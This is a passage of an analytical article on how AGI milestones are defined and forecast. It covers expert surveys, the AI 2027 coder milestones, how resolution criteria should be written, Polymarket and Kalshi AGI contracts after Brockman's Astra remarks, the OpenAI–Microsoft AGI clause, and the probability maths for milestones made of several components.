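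| Availability | Feasibility is enough | A commercially available system |

LEAP's definition puts an at-least-k-of-n rule inside an "all" rule. A system may fail at one task in ten within an occupation, but it must reach 90% in every occupation. A system that could do 99% of all office work would still fall short if the remaining 1% were concentrated in one small profession. The definition is easier to meet than HLMI in some ways, because it leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost, and harder in others, because it sets a stricter human standard and requires a product on sale.

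A footnote to the same article describes AGI differently, as a commercial system that exceeds top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. This changes the scope from "every occupation" to something close to "most", and raises the standard from the 90th percentile to the very best.

LEAP asked about the arrival of such a system indirectly, by asking for the chance that more than half of its panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80%. When asked for the date, assuming this does happen, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. On the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

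A heading in the Institute's article shortens this to a median forecast that AGI will occur by 2050, which drops the condition. To get an ordinary forecast, someone has to multiply the conditional chance by the chance that the condition holds:

P(agreed by 2050) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The expert forecasts thus imply about a 40% chance by 2050, not 50%. The same method gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional median is the date when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, since 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50. If the probability between 2050 and 2065 is spread evenly, that date falls in the late 2050s. These figures give only a rough idea of how much the condition matters, because they treat the panel's medians as one person's forecast.

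Requiring agreement may delay the date further. A panellist who expects the technology in 2045 but thinks colleagues will argue about it for five years should answer 2050. On the other hand, no panellist can test a system in every non-physical occupation, so a majority might declare AGI while the system still falls short in a few of them.

LEAP's date of 2050 is later than AI Impacts' 2042 for HLMI, although the definitions alone would suggest the opposite order, since HLMI covers more work and allows no failures. The surveys differ in who answered, what conditions were attached to the question and how the answers were combined. Together, these differences evidently outweighed the difference between "every task" and "90%".

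### How the panel has done on nearer questions

LEAP also asked for a forecast that can be checked much sooner than those for 2050. It concerned a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a human expert, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest task length at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

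On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. With more than seven months of the year left, that figure was already above the public's median and just below the other two.

The panel's longer forecast on the same benchmark now looks slow as well. The median expert gave an even chance that a model would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Getting from three hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings. For models to reach eight hours only in 2030, each doubling would have to take over two and a half years, yet the figure had just doubled while the survey was open.

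The panel's expectations have also risen. In both 2025 and 2026, LEAP asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, on a ten-level scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

These results suggest that the panel has underestimated how fast models improve at software tasks, but they are weaker evidence that a 2050 forecast for AGI is too late. A forecaster can underestimate progress in programming and still be right that the last few occupations will take decades, because LEAP's milestone depends on the slowest occupation, while METR's benchmark covers an area where AI has advanced unusually fast.

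### Automating one occupation

A milestone based on a single occupation doesn't depend on when the last job in the economy is automated. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses programming at an AI company because automating it could speed up AI development.

*AI 2027*, the scenario the group published in April 2025, relied on a milestone called the superhuman coder. A company reaches this milestone when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers. On average, each agent must also finish the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Multiplying the two figures gives the output of 900 top engineers for every engineer on staff. The tasks include running experiments but not choosing which ones to run.

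A system could therefore write code better than any human and still miss the milestone because it was too slow or used too much computing power. AI Futures Project's newer forecasts use a simpler milestone, the automated coder, which its *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes as the full automation of coding. The group has also defined it as the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

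These two descriptions of the automated coder don't quite match. Full automation requires AI to do every coding task, but a company could prefer AI without engineers to engineers without AI even if the AI did a few tasks poorly, because its great speed at most tasks could make up for them. The company's choice is therefore closer to a compensatory score, and AI could meet that standard before full automation. The standard is also hard to observe, since no company is likely to make the choice in that form.

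The group's dates have moved in both directions. In December 2025 its new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had, largely because the group assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before that point. By November 2026 the group had published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which is cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). An intelligence explosion is a rapid cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems. The group expects full coding automation to come first, so the title implies that this will happen by 2027 too.

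Evidence from inside the AI companies is now mixed. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses a METR investigation of Anthropic. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and judged that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, many people moved their forecasts earlier as a result.

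In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI to argue that real work is much messier than benchmark tasks. From June to October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. This slow growth could be consistent with faster progress overall, because a company's models can improve twice as fast as before and still fail at long, badly specified jobs. Those failures matter more for the automated coder milestone than the average rate of progress does, since a company that fired all its engineers would also have to leave the messy work to AI.

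## Writing criteria that settle the question

Resolution criteria need to be clear and to depend on facts that somebody can find out. Whether a company would rather fire its programmers than give up AI is a fairly clear test, but nobody outside the company could know the answer.

Tetlock's clairvoyance test checks only whether a question is clear. A question passes if someone who knew every future fact, including what goes on inside laboratories, could settle it from the written text alone. Decision analysts had earlier used much the same idea, which they called the "clarity test".

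More exactly, let h be one complete way the future could go. The criteria should work as a rule f that gives each h a single outcome:

f(h) = Yes, No or annulled

A question passes if careful readers would all resolve it the same way, whatever happens. Most wordings pass in most futures. If AI research stopped tomorrow, even "Will we have AGI by 2030?" would have an obvious answer. Readers disagree when a system nearly qualifies, which is also when people care most about the result.

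Passing the test is not enough, because real administrators know far less than a clairvoyant. They would not know, for example, if a company's secret model met every condition. Even a clairvoyant who knew everything that happened would not know what could have happened, and the Marcus–Brundage bet depends on whether a task was feasible at modest cost, even if nobody tried it.

### A checklist, and a question that fails it

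Here is an invented example of a badly written question: "Will AI reach human level by 2030? It must pass a Turing test, do well on a hard science exam and learn new video games as quickly as a person."

| Line of the checklist | What the criteria should state | Fault in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The result that counts, and how many attempts are allowed | "Pass", "do well" and "as quickly as a person" have no numbers |
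| Test conditions | The version of each test, the time limit, the tools, and what counts as one system | Three separate programs could share the tests |
| Date | The deadline, and whether it applies to the test or to its publication | "By 2030" could end with 2029 or with 2030 |
| Named source | Whose report counts | A developer's boast might be enough |
| Lost test | What replaces a test that nobody runs any more | The question could stay open on a dead test |
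| Decider | Who rules, and on which points | Nobody has the job |
| Annulment | The situations that cancel the question | An administrator would have to improvise |

The first three lines follow directly from the clairvoyance test, since they define what the question means. The other four are needed because administrators have limited information and authors can't foresee everything.

A corrected version, also illustrative, might be: "Will one AI system meet all three conditions below, in tests held between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030 (UTC)?"

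- **Conversation.** Ten judges each spend two hours questioning the system and five people by text. At least five judges rate the system as more human than at least one of the people.
- **Science.** The system scores at least 80% on the theory paper of an International Physics Olympiad held after its developer fixed the model's weights. Two former Olympiad markers grade the answers without knowing who wrote them.
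- **Games.** The system scores at least 90% on the private games of ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's Standard harness.
- **System and attempts.** The weights stay the same throughout, but the instructions may differ. Each system gets one attempt at each test.
- **Source.** An organisation independent of the developer publishes the full results by 31 March 2031.
- **Lost test.** If there is no Physics Olympiad in a given year, that year's International Chemistry Olympiad replaces it. If ARC Prize stops testing, another laboratory may run the same games under the last published settings.
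- **Decider.** Three people, named when the question opens and barred from forecasting on it, rule by majority on whether a test met these conditions. They can't change a threshold.
- **Annulment.** The question is void if a test disappears and its replacement is also unavailable. Otherwise, if no system has qualified, it resolves No.

The clause about a missing Olympiad is a sensible precaution, because the organisers postponed the 2020 event during the pandemic.

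Precision doesn't make the tests good proxies. Even if a clairvoyant could easily settle the repaired question, a system that passed might still be hopeless at most jobs. The question's author also still has to choose the thresholds, and the checklist only requires the author to do so publicly before the question opens.

The repaired question also resolves No if nobody organises the two-hour conversations. Its probability is therefore a product:

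P(Yes) = P(capable) × P(tested, if capable) × P(passes, if capable and tested)

Multiplying invented values of 60%, 50% and 90% gives 27%. A reader who took that as the chance of a capable system would underestimate it by more than half. An author can reduce the difference by paying for the tests in advance, or by recording a separate forecast of whether anyone will run them.

### What to do when a test disappears

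If a test is no longer available and has no replacement, an author can drop that component, treat it as unmet, or annul the question. Dropping the component makes the milestone easier to reach, and treating it as unmet makes the milestone impossible to reach. Annulment avoids both problems, but the exact rule for it matters more than it seems to.

If a test is lost, administrators distort the forecasts by annulling the question only when every other component has been met. This rule is logically correct and saves as many results as possible. If another component is clearly unmet at the deadline, the conjunction is false whatever the lost test would have shown, so the question can resolve No.

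Suppose a forecaster thinks a system has a 40% chance of meeting the first two components and, if it does, a 50% chance of meeting the third, for a joint probability of 20%. Suppose there is also an independent 50% chance that the third test disappears. The question then has a 10% chance of resolving Yes, a 70% chance of resolving No, and a 20% chance that the administrators annul it. Forecasters are scored only if the question resolves, so the forecast with the best expected score is 0.10/0.80, or 12.5%.

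The forecaster believes 20% but does best by entering 12.5%, because annulment removes only futures in which AI was doing well. If administrators instead annulled the question whenever the test disappeared, regardless of the other components, the figure would be 0.10/0.50, or 20% again. The repaired question uses this second rule. It discards more results, but the remaining forecasts reflect what forecasters believe, provided the test's disappearance is unrelated to AI progress.

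### Barnett's repair of the Turing test

Matthew Barnett's 2022 Metaculus question on a long, informed, adversarial Turing test is a real repair of this kind. Barnett presented it as a clearer and more thorough definition of AGI than an earlier operationalisation, which he considered out of date. He defined each of the three adjectives:

- A long test has the AI communicate with the judges for at least two consecutive hours.
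- In an informed test, every judge and every human participant has an expert-level understanding of current AI and of the ways it fails.
- An adversarial test requires the judges to try in good faith to expose the machine, while the human participants try to show that they are human.

The AI passes if at least 50% of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five human participants, a judge counts towards that 50% if they rate the AI as more human than at least one of the five.

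This rule depends less on luck than the Loebner one does, but only if there are enough people in the test. Consider an AI that imitates people perfectly, so that each judge can only guess. With five human participants, the chance that a given judge doesn't put the AI last is 5/6. With four judges who guess independently, the chance that at least two of them do this is:

1 − (1/6)^4 − 4 × (5/6) × (1/6)^3 = 98.4%

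With one human participant, each judge can only guess, with even odds, and a perfect imitator's chance of passing falls to 11/16, or 69%, the same as in a Loebner final. Barnett didn't fix the number of participants or judges, so an organiser's decision about how many people to invite could make a perfect imitator fail almost a third of the time.

The rule is also more lenient than the word "adversarial" suggests. Judges guessing which of six candidates is the machine would be right one time in six, but an AI can pass even when half the judges identify it, which is three times the rate expected from guessing. An AI that passes is hard for experts to identify, but it may still be distinguishable from a person.

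Barnett's question resolves on the date of the first credible document reporting a pass, and it does not limit the number of attempts. If a system had a 10% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, its chance of passing at least one would be 65%.

Metaculus administrators decide whether a test was well designed and try to exclude tests that involved cheating, conflicts of interest or participants who ignored the rules. "Expert-level" has no definition, and every judge and participant must meet that standard, so a dispute about one person could invalidate a test. Even so, two readers are much more likely to agree on this question than on whether a chatbot "reliably" passes a Loebner-type test.

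### Strict rules or a judge's discretion

The best argument for strict rules is that they let people forecast the event itself rather than how a judge will rule on it. a16z crypto's *What to do when prediction markets fail* explains that when traders don't know how a contract will be settled, its price reflects both the chance of the event and their guesses about the ruling. Strict rules also give losing traders fewer grounds to dispute the outcome.

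But a strict rule can make the result depend on the wrong fact. One contract on when a US government shutdown would end paid out according to the website of the Office of Personnel Management. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the agency didn't update its page until the 13th, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. Another contract, on territory in Ukraine, relied on a particular online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the outcome.

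The best argument for discretion is that no author can foresee every way a source might fail, and those cases support it. A sensible judge would have noticed that the shutdown was over. The argument is even stronger for AI questions that stay open for a decade, because benchmarks go out of use and companies change what they sell.

Discretion goes wrong when nobody can predict how the judges will use it. More than $200 million rode on whether Ukraine's President Zelensky would wear a suit. He appeared in an outfit that the BBC and others described as one, and the market first resolved Yes. Holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency whose owners vote on disputed results, then challenged the decision, and it became No. The concern about conflicts of interest is obvious, since people who vote on a result may have money on it. (The essay's publisher has an interest too. It invests in cryptocurrency companies,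 and the essay explores settling contracts with language models and crypto.)

A reasonable compromise is to let judges decide facts but not change thresholds. The panel in the repaired question works that way. Barnett gives administrators somewhat more discretion, because they can reject a poorly designed test, but they can't change his 50% and 20% thresholds.

### Contracts that depend on an announcement

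All these criteria concern what a system can do. The AGI contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi instead depend on what a company announces, which is much easier to check. Nobody has to recruit judges or buy computing time, and a news search may settle the question in minutes. But traders must then also forecast what the company's lawyers and marketing staff will do.

The Polymarket wording in the table comes from the contract for 2025, as Struct, a site that tracks market trades, reproduces it. The successor contract covers announcements before 2027 and opens with the same words. The other real-money rules come from Solflare, which resells Kalshi's contracts, including from Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*

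| Contract | What counts as Yes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, OpenAI | OpenAI or an official representative announces that it has created an AGI | Mainly OpenAI or its representative, but also a consensus of credible reporting |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI announces by the end of 2029 that it has attained AGI | OpenAI |
| Kalshi, any company | A company officially and explicitly announces, before 2031, that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI | Company statements, US securities filings and 19 news organisations |

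Kalshi's any-company contract is by far the most careful of the three. It excludes announcements of "AGI-like", "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" systems, or of progress "toward AGI", unless the company also states explicitly that it has achieved AGI. The company must be publicly traded, or a verifiable private firm covered by at least two of the listed business news sources. This stops someone from registering a company just to announce AGI. Kalshi also bars trading by employees of the listed sources and by anyone with important non-public information, which is a sensible precaution when a few executives control the outcome.

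Polymarket's rules leave more to the judgment of whoever resolves the contract. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* classifies the contract as having several sources and no rule for choosing between them if they disagree. Approved proposers submit an outcome, which stands unless somebody disputes it. Disputes can go to the same UMA voters who ruled on whether Zelensky had worn a suit.

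The missing tie-break has caused a dispute before. After Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. According to a16z crypto, traders with over $6 million in contracts then argued over whether "official information" or a "consensus of credible reporting" should prevail. The Polymarket AGI contract uses the same two kinds of source. It calls official information "primary", but that doesn't settle what to do if the press reports an announcement and the company denies having made one.

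### Brockman's remarks and the contracts

Almost exactly this happened when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing before the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might later see Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. He called it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

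When asked directly whether he thought OpenAI had reached AGI, he went further and said that, for him personally, "we're there", according to a Hebrew-language news report, ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*. The company was more cautious in writing and made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "at best" a very poorly defined term, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*.

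Under Kalshi's any-company contract, the answer is most clearly No. "The AGI era" isn't on its list of excluded phrases, but Brockman's remarks didn't include an explicit official statement that the company had achieved AGI. "We're there" means that only as a reply to the reporter's question, and he offered it as his own view. The answer is probably also No under Kalshi's OpenAI contract, since OpenAI is its only source and the launch materials don't claim that the company has achieved AGI.

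Polymarket's contract is harder to settle. Brockman, as company president speaking at an official briefing, was surely an "official representative", and he said that OpenAI had reached AGI. Some of the press treated this as an announcement, as in the headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. But "announces" normally means speaking for the company, and Brockman did not do so when a reporter gave him the chance. No is the better reading, but a trader holding Yes would have had a serious case.

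The acceptable evidence for Mantic's play-money question about an earlier model, *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?*, included "statements from key executives". If the Astra question had used this looser rule, Brockman's answer would probably have reversed the result.

If a contract requires a company to announce its own achievement, a statement by anyone else can't settle it. For example, Nvidia's Jensen Huang declared in September that AGI had arrived, but he was a supplier praising a customer's model, Astra. He added that Astra had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he had deleted an earlier post that gave the number as 300,000.

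Huang's remark to the podcaster Lex Fridman in March is harder to rule out: "I think we've achieved AGI" (Fortune, 2026). Unlike Brockman's remarks, it has almost exactly the form that Kalshi requires, so a list of approved verbs is not enough to exclude it. But "we" could mean Nvidia, the industry or humanity, and Huang was answering Fridman's odd definition of AGI as an AI that could build a technology business worth $1 billion. The requirement that a company "officially" announce its own achievement does exclude the remark.

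### What the prices covered

Before the launch, traders thought an announcement in 2026 was unlikely. The Information had earlier reported prices of 11% to 15% on the two sites for an announcement the following year. Kalshi's OpenAI contract was at 15% in early April 2026 for the period before 2027, and Polymarket's was at 12% in early June. Kalshi's any-company contract was much higher in June, at 64% for an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. It covered more companies and a longer period, although its wording is stricter.

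A price of 12% doesn't mean that traders saw a 12% chance of a clear announcement. As an illustration, suppose they gave a 5% chance to a formal declaration, which would certainly count, and a 35% chance to an ambiguous remark like Brockman's, which would have a one-in-five chance of counting. The price would be:

0.05 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.12

More than half of it would then come from how the judges might read a vague statement.

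Polymarket's contract apparently did not pay out immediately after the briefing. Four days later, on 7 September, Benzinga was still promising readers of *Jensen Huang Says AGI Has Arrived* (2026) the odds that crypto bettors gave to an OpenAI announcement before 2027. That is consistent with Brockman's words not counting as an announcement, but it doesn't show that a judge had ruled on them. The contract for 2025 drew about 1,000 traders and $358,000 in trades, the last of which priced Yes at a tenth of a cent.

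### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The contractual trigger that Brockman mentioned was in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor. For years, more money probably depended on this definition of AGI than on any other, and the companies rewrote it several times.

| Version | What counted as AGI | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Original terms | A highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board |
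| Terms that the press reported in 2024 | Systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit | Not public |
| October 2025 | No public definition | OpenAI would declare it, and an independent expert panel would verify it |
| April 2026 | No longer affects the payments | Nobody needs to |

OpenAI said on its website that Microsoft's licences covered only pre-AGI technology, and that OpenAI's own board would determine when AGI had arrived. The definition of AGI came from OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles. As Business Standard points out, the definition has two parts, broad ability and autonomy. It requires a system to outperform humans at "most" work, but doesn't specify whether that means most jobs, most hours or most wages, or which humans the system has to beat. The board also had an interest in the answer, because declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI from obligations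 to Microsoft.

The reported profit test did better on the checklist because accountants can measure profit. But profit was a poor proxy for generality, since many narrow products might together earn $100 billion, while a general system might earn little if competitors sold similar ones cheaply. The clairvoyant would also have difficulty with the word "able", because it again requires judging what could have happened but did not. For example, a company might argue that its system could earn the money if it raised its prices.

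In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until then. Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI, so a declaration mattered less to it than before. The panel removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but the announcement gave it no definition to apply, so the panel's discretion replaced the earlier rule.

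The April 2026 amendment made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of its technical progress. Value the Markets' *Impact of the AGI Agreement Termination on Microsoft and OpenAI* treated this as the end of the AGI agreement. Brockman could therefore talk about the AGI era five months later without starting a dispute over billions of dollars.

That change may matter as much as a new model to anyone trading on an AGI announcement. It removed a financial reason for OpenAI to declare AGI and a reason for Microsoft to contest the declaration. Neither effect has anything to do with what AI systems can do, and it's hard to tell which is larger.

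### Who gets to define AGI

The Microsoft clause illustrates a problem that *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tries to make measurable. The paper's framework, DAF-AGI, scores definitions of AGI on how well they would let people settle a public claim, not on whether they capture the true meaning of intelligence. It gives each definition ranked scores on five criteria. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it and who may revise it.

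Like the clairvoyance test, the framework aims to expose hidden choices. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks", for example, leaves open which humans, which tasks, and how much access and effort each side gets. The audit also exposes problems that the clairvoyance test misses. A clairvoyant could easily settle "OpenAI's board declares AGI", but the audit would show that one company with a stake in the outcome controls both the declaration and its timing.

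Aguilera Briones applied the framework to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He used evidence from 2024 and 2025 and grouped definitions by what they count as an achievement.

| Approach to defining AGI | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Levels of capability | No |
| Profile of mental abilities | No |
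| Efficiency at learning new skills | No |
| Replacement of human labour | Undetermined without evidence about jobs |
| Rejection of AGI as a useful category | Refuses to answer |

The facts about the systems are the same in every row. A question that depends on "AGI" without specifying a row therefore fails the clairvoyance test, because even someone who knew all the facts couldn't answer it.

The scores deserve caution because Aguilera Briones chose, grouped and scored the definitions himself. He acknowledges that the framework still needs independent users and tests of whether they agree. Without those tests, nobody knows whether two competent people would give a definition the same score, which is the kind of agreement the framework is meant to promote.

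### How often questions fail

The best recent numbers come from FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts. Other agents then rated each question on quality, ambiguity and whether a machine could resolve it. The team kept only questions with top marks on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499, about one in nine.

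After the questions came due, an expert forecaster resolved a random sample of 100 by hand, spending an average of 13 minutes on each. Three had to be annulled. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the whole set was defective, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. They put Metaculus' historical annulment rate at about 8%.

All three failures fall under the "named source" line of the checklist. In two cases the permitted sources never published the necessary data, and in the third a US government shutdown stopped the data collection. All three questions had passed several rounds of checking.

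The difference from Metaculus is probably real for these questions. If the true rate were 8%, a random sample of 100 questions would contain three or fewer failures only about 4% of the time. But the comparison favors the machines, because their questions closed within about three months and mostly concerned regulations, court cases, markets and other current news. Metaculus also has questions that run for decades, which gives sources much more time to disappear.

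Counting annulments also misses some badly written questions. Outside forecasters read 149 of the generated questions and rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, about twice the estimated annulment rate. They may have been too harsh, and some flawed questions probably resolve without trouble because the case that would expose the flaw never comes up.

The automatic resolver, a group of AI agents, was much worse at recognising questions that should be annulled than at answering valid ones. It missed two of the three annulments in the sample. The agents that used Google's Gemini 3 Pro would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions by themselves, because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the rules allowed the source. Anyone who wants language models to settle contracts, as a16z crypto's essay contemplates, would have to fix this first, because the judge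 of an AGI contract must recognise when a confident headline does not meet the contract's rules for an announcement.

A question about a conjunctive milestone has more ways to fail, because a serious defect in any one component can cancel it. Suppose each component has an 8% chance of such a defect, and the defects are unrelated. A question with four components then has about a 28% chance of being cancelled (1 − 0.92^4), and one with ten components has about a 57% chance. Real defects are often related, since one author writes all the criteria and one organisation may run several of the tests, and that would lower these chances.

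## From the parts to the whole: calculating a joint probability

Once each component has clear criteria, a forecaster can estimate its individual probability, called its marginal probability. The joint probability depends on these marginal probabilities and on whether the components tend to fail together or separately.

Suppose a milestone has four components: an exam, a programming test, a long conversation and a robotics task. A forecaster thinks AI has a 95% chance of meeting the first by 2030, 90% for the second, 80% for the third and 50% for the fourth. All numbers for this milestone are illustrative.

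### The highest and lowest possible answers

Suppose AI fails the exam in 5 of 100 equally likely futures, the programming test in 10, the conversation in 20 and the robotics task in 50.

If no two failures ever fall in the same future, they take up 5 + 10 + 20 + 50 = 85 futures, and AI reaches the milestone in the other 15. If the failures overlap as much as possible, they all fall within the 50 futures in which the robotics task fails, and AI reaches the milestone in the other 50. The joint probability must therefore lie between 15% and 50%. For n components with marginal probabilities p1 to pn:

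max(0, p1 + p2 + … + pn − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n) ≤ min(p1, p2, …, pn)

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, and they hold however the components are related. A forecaster who accepts the four marginal probabilities therefore can't consistently give the milestone a probability of 10% or 60%.

The wider the gap between the bounds, the more the relationship between the components matters. If the first three components each had a 99% chance, the bounds would be 47% and 50%, so the relationship could change the answer by at most three percentage points. For ten components at 80% each, the bounds are 0% and 80%, so the marginal probabilities alone barely constrain the milestone's probability.

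If the components are independent, the joint probability is their product:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 34.2%

Independence is a strong claim about how the components are related, so it isn't a neutral choice for a forecaster who doesn't know. Someone who believes the components are independent would still give the robotics task a 50% chance after learning that AI had failed the exam, the programming test and the conversation.

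### Adding a shared cause

Suppose there is a 60% chance that overall AI progress will be fast and a 40% chance that it will be slow. Each component is more likely if progress is fast.

| Component (illustration) | Fast world | Slow world | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | 100% | 87.5% | 95% |
| Programming test | 98% | 78% | 90% |
| Conversation | 95% | 57.5% | 80% |
| Robotics task | 75% | 12.5% | 50% |

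The last column is the average across the worlds, weighted by the chance of each. For the robotics task, this is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 50%. The marginal probabilities are the same as before.

To find the joint probability, first multiply the four figures within each world. This gives 69.8% for the fast world and 4.9% for the slow one. Then weight the two results by the chance of each world:

0.6 × 69.8% + 0.4 × 4.9% = 43.9%

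The joint probability has risen from 34% to about 44%, although the forecaster has not become more optimistic about any single component. It rose because the failures now cluster in the slow world, where one failure is enough to miss the milestone and a second or third makes no difference.

The general version allows any number of worlds w:

P(all n) = the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w) × P(C1 given w) × … × P(Cn given w)

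This shared-factor model assumes the components are independent within each world. If they share a second cause, such as the supply of chips, the forecaster needs more worlds to represent it.

A shared factor raises the joint probability above the product of the components' probabilities when it pushes all the components in the same direction, but it can also lower the joint probability. Suppose two components each have a 50% chance overall but compete for the same researchers. In one scenario the first has an 80% chance and the second 20%, and in an equally likely scenario the figures are reversed. The joint probability is then 16%, compared with 25% under independence.

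### The chain rule

Another way to calculate the joint probability doesn't require naming a cause:

P(all n) = P(C1) × P(C2 given C1) × P(C3 given C1 and C2) × … × P(Cn given all the others)

This is the chain rule, and it holds for any events. Applied to the two-world example, it gives 95% × 90.6% × 83.1% × 61.3% = 43.9%, the same as before. The last factor, 61.3%, is above 50% because success on the first three components raises the probability of the fast world from 60% to 78%, which raises the chance of success on the robotics task.

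A common mistake is to use a marginal probability where the rule requires a conditional one. Using the marginal 50% for the last step would lower the result to 36%. One published estimate for transformative AI by 2043 multiplies the probabilities of ten steps, so it depends on each probability being conditional on the earlier steps.

The components can go in any order. Starting with the robotics task gives 50% × 91.3% × 96.7% × 99.4%, which has the same product. This order may be easier to think about, since an AI that has mastered robotics would almost certainly pass the other three tests.

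A same-system clause adds a step to the calculation. The 44% is the chance that AI meets all four components, possibly with different systems. If there is a 90% chance, given that outcome, that a single system meets all four by the deadline, the probability of the milestone falls to about 39%.

### The date of the last component

Many forecasts concern a date instead of a fixed deadline. If T1 to Tn are the dates on which AI first meets each component, and T is the date of the milestone, then:

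T = max(T1, T2, …, Tn)

P(T ≤ t) = P(T1 ≤ t and T2 ≤ t and … and Tn ≤ t)

Suppose a milestone requires two independent components, each with a median date of 2030. There are four equally likely cases: both arrive by 2030, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The milestone arrives by 2030 only if both components do, which has a 25% chance, so its median date must be later than 2030. If the two components have identical forecasts, the milestone's median is the date by which each component has a 71% chance of having arrived, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5.

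The next table extends the illustration to more components. In the "partly shared" column, each component's delay is the sum of a delay shared by all of them and a delay of its own. Both come from the same symmetric distribution centred on zero, and a negative delay means early arrival. All n components arrive by 2030 only if the shared delay is the smallest of n + 1 independent draws, so the probability is 1/(n + 1). In the "lockstep" column, all the components arrive together. The last column assumes independent dates that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years.

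| Components, each with a median of 2030 | All by 2030 if independent | If delays are partly shared | If in lockstep | Median date if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 2030 |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 50% | 2032 |
| 4 | 6% | 20% | 50% | 2034 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 50% | 2036 |

The milestone's median date cannot be earlier than the latest median date among its components, however the components depend on one another. The two dates are almost the same when one component is much slower than the others.

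Suppose three components each have a median of 2028 and a standard deviation of two years, while robotics has a median of 2036 and a standard deviation of five. If all four are independent, the milestone's median is 2036. Moving the three faster components forward by two years would not change that date, but moving robotics forward by the same amount would change it to about 2034. The faster components still lower the chance of an early date. Robotics has a 12% chance of arriving by 2030, but the whole milestone has only a 7% chance.

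Whether a milestone includes physical work can therefore affect its date more than all the other components together. Hendrycks and colleagues leave motor skills and touch out of their AGI score because they want to measure the mind, not the body. Metaculus' harder question includes the model car, and in October 2025 its median was four years later than the median for a very similar two-hour Turing test. A slow robotics component could explain much of that gap, but different people forecast the two questions, so the comparison is rough.

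### Do AI capabilities improve together?

The fast and slow worlds above are invented. To find out how real capabilities are related, researchers collect many models' scores on many benchmarks. They then use factor analysis or a similar method to look for a few hidden factors that explain why the scores vary together. If one factor explains most of the variation, a model that scores higher than others on one test usually does so on the other tests too.

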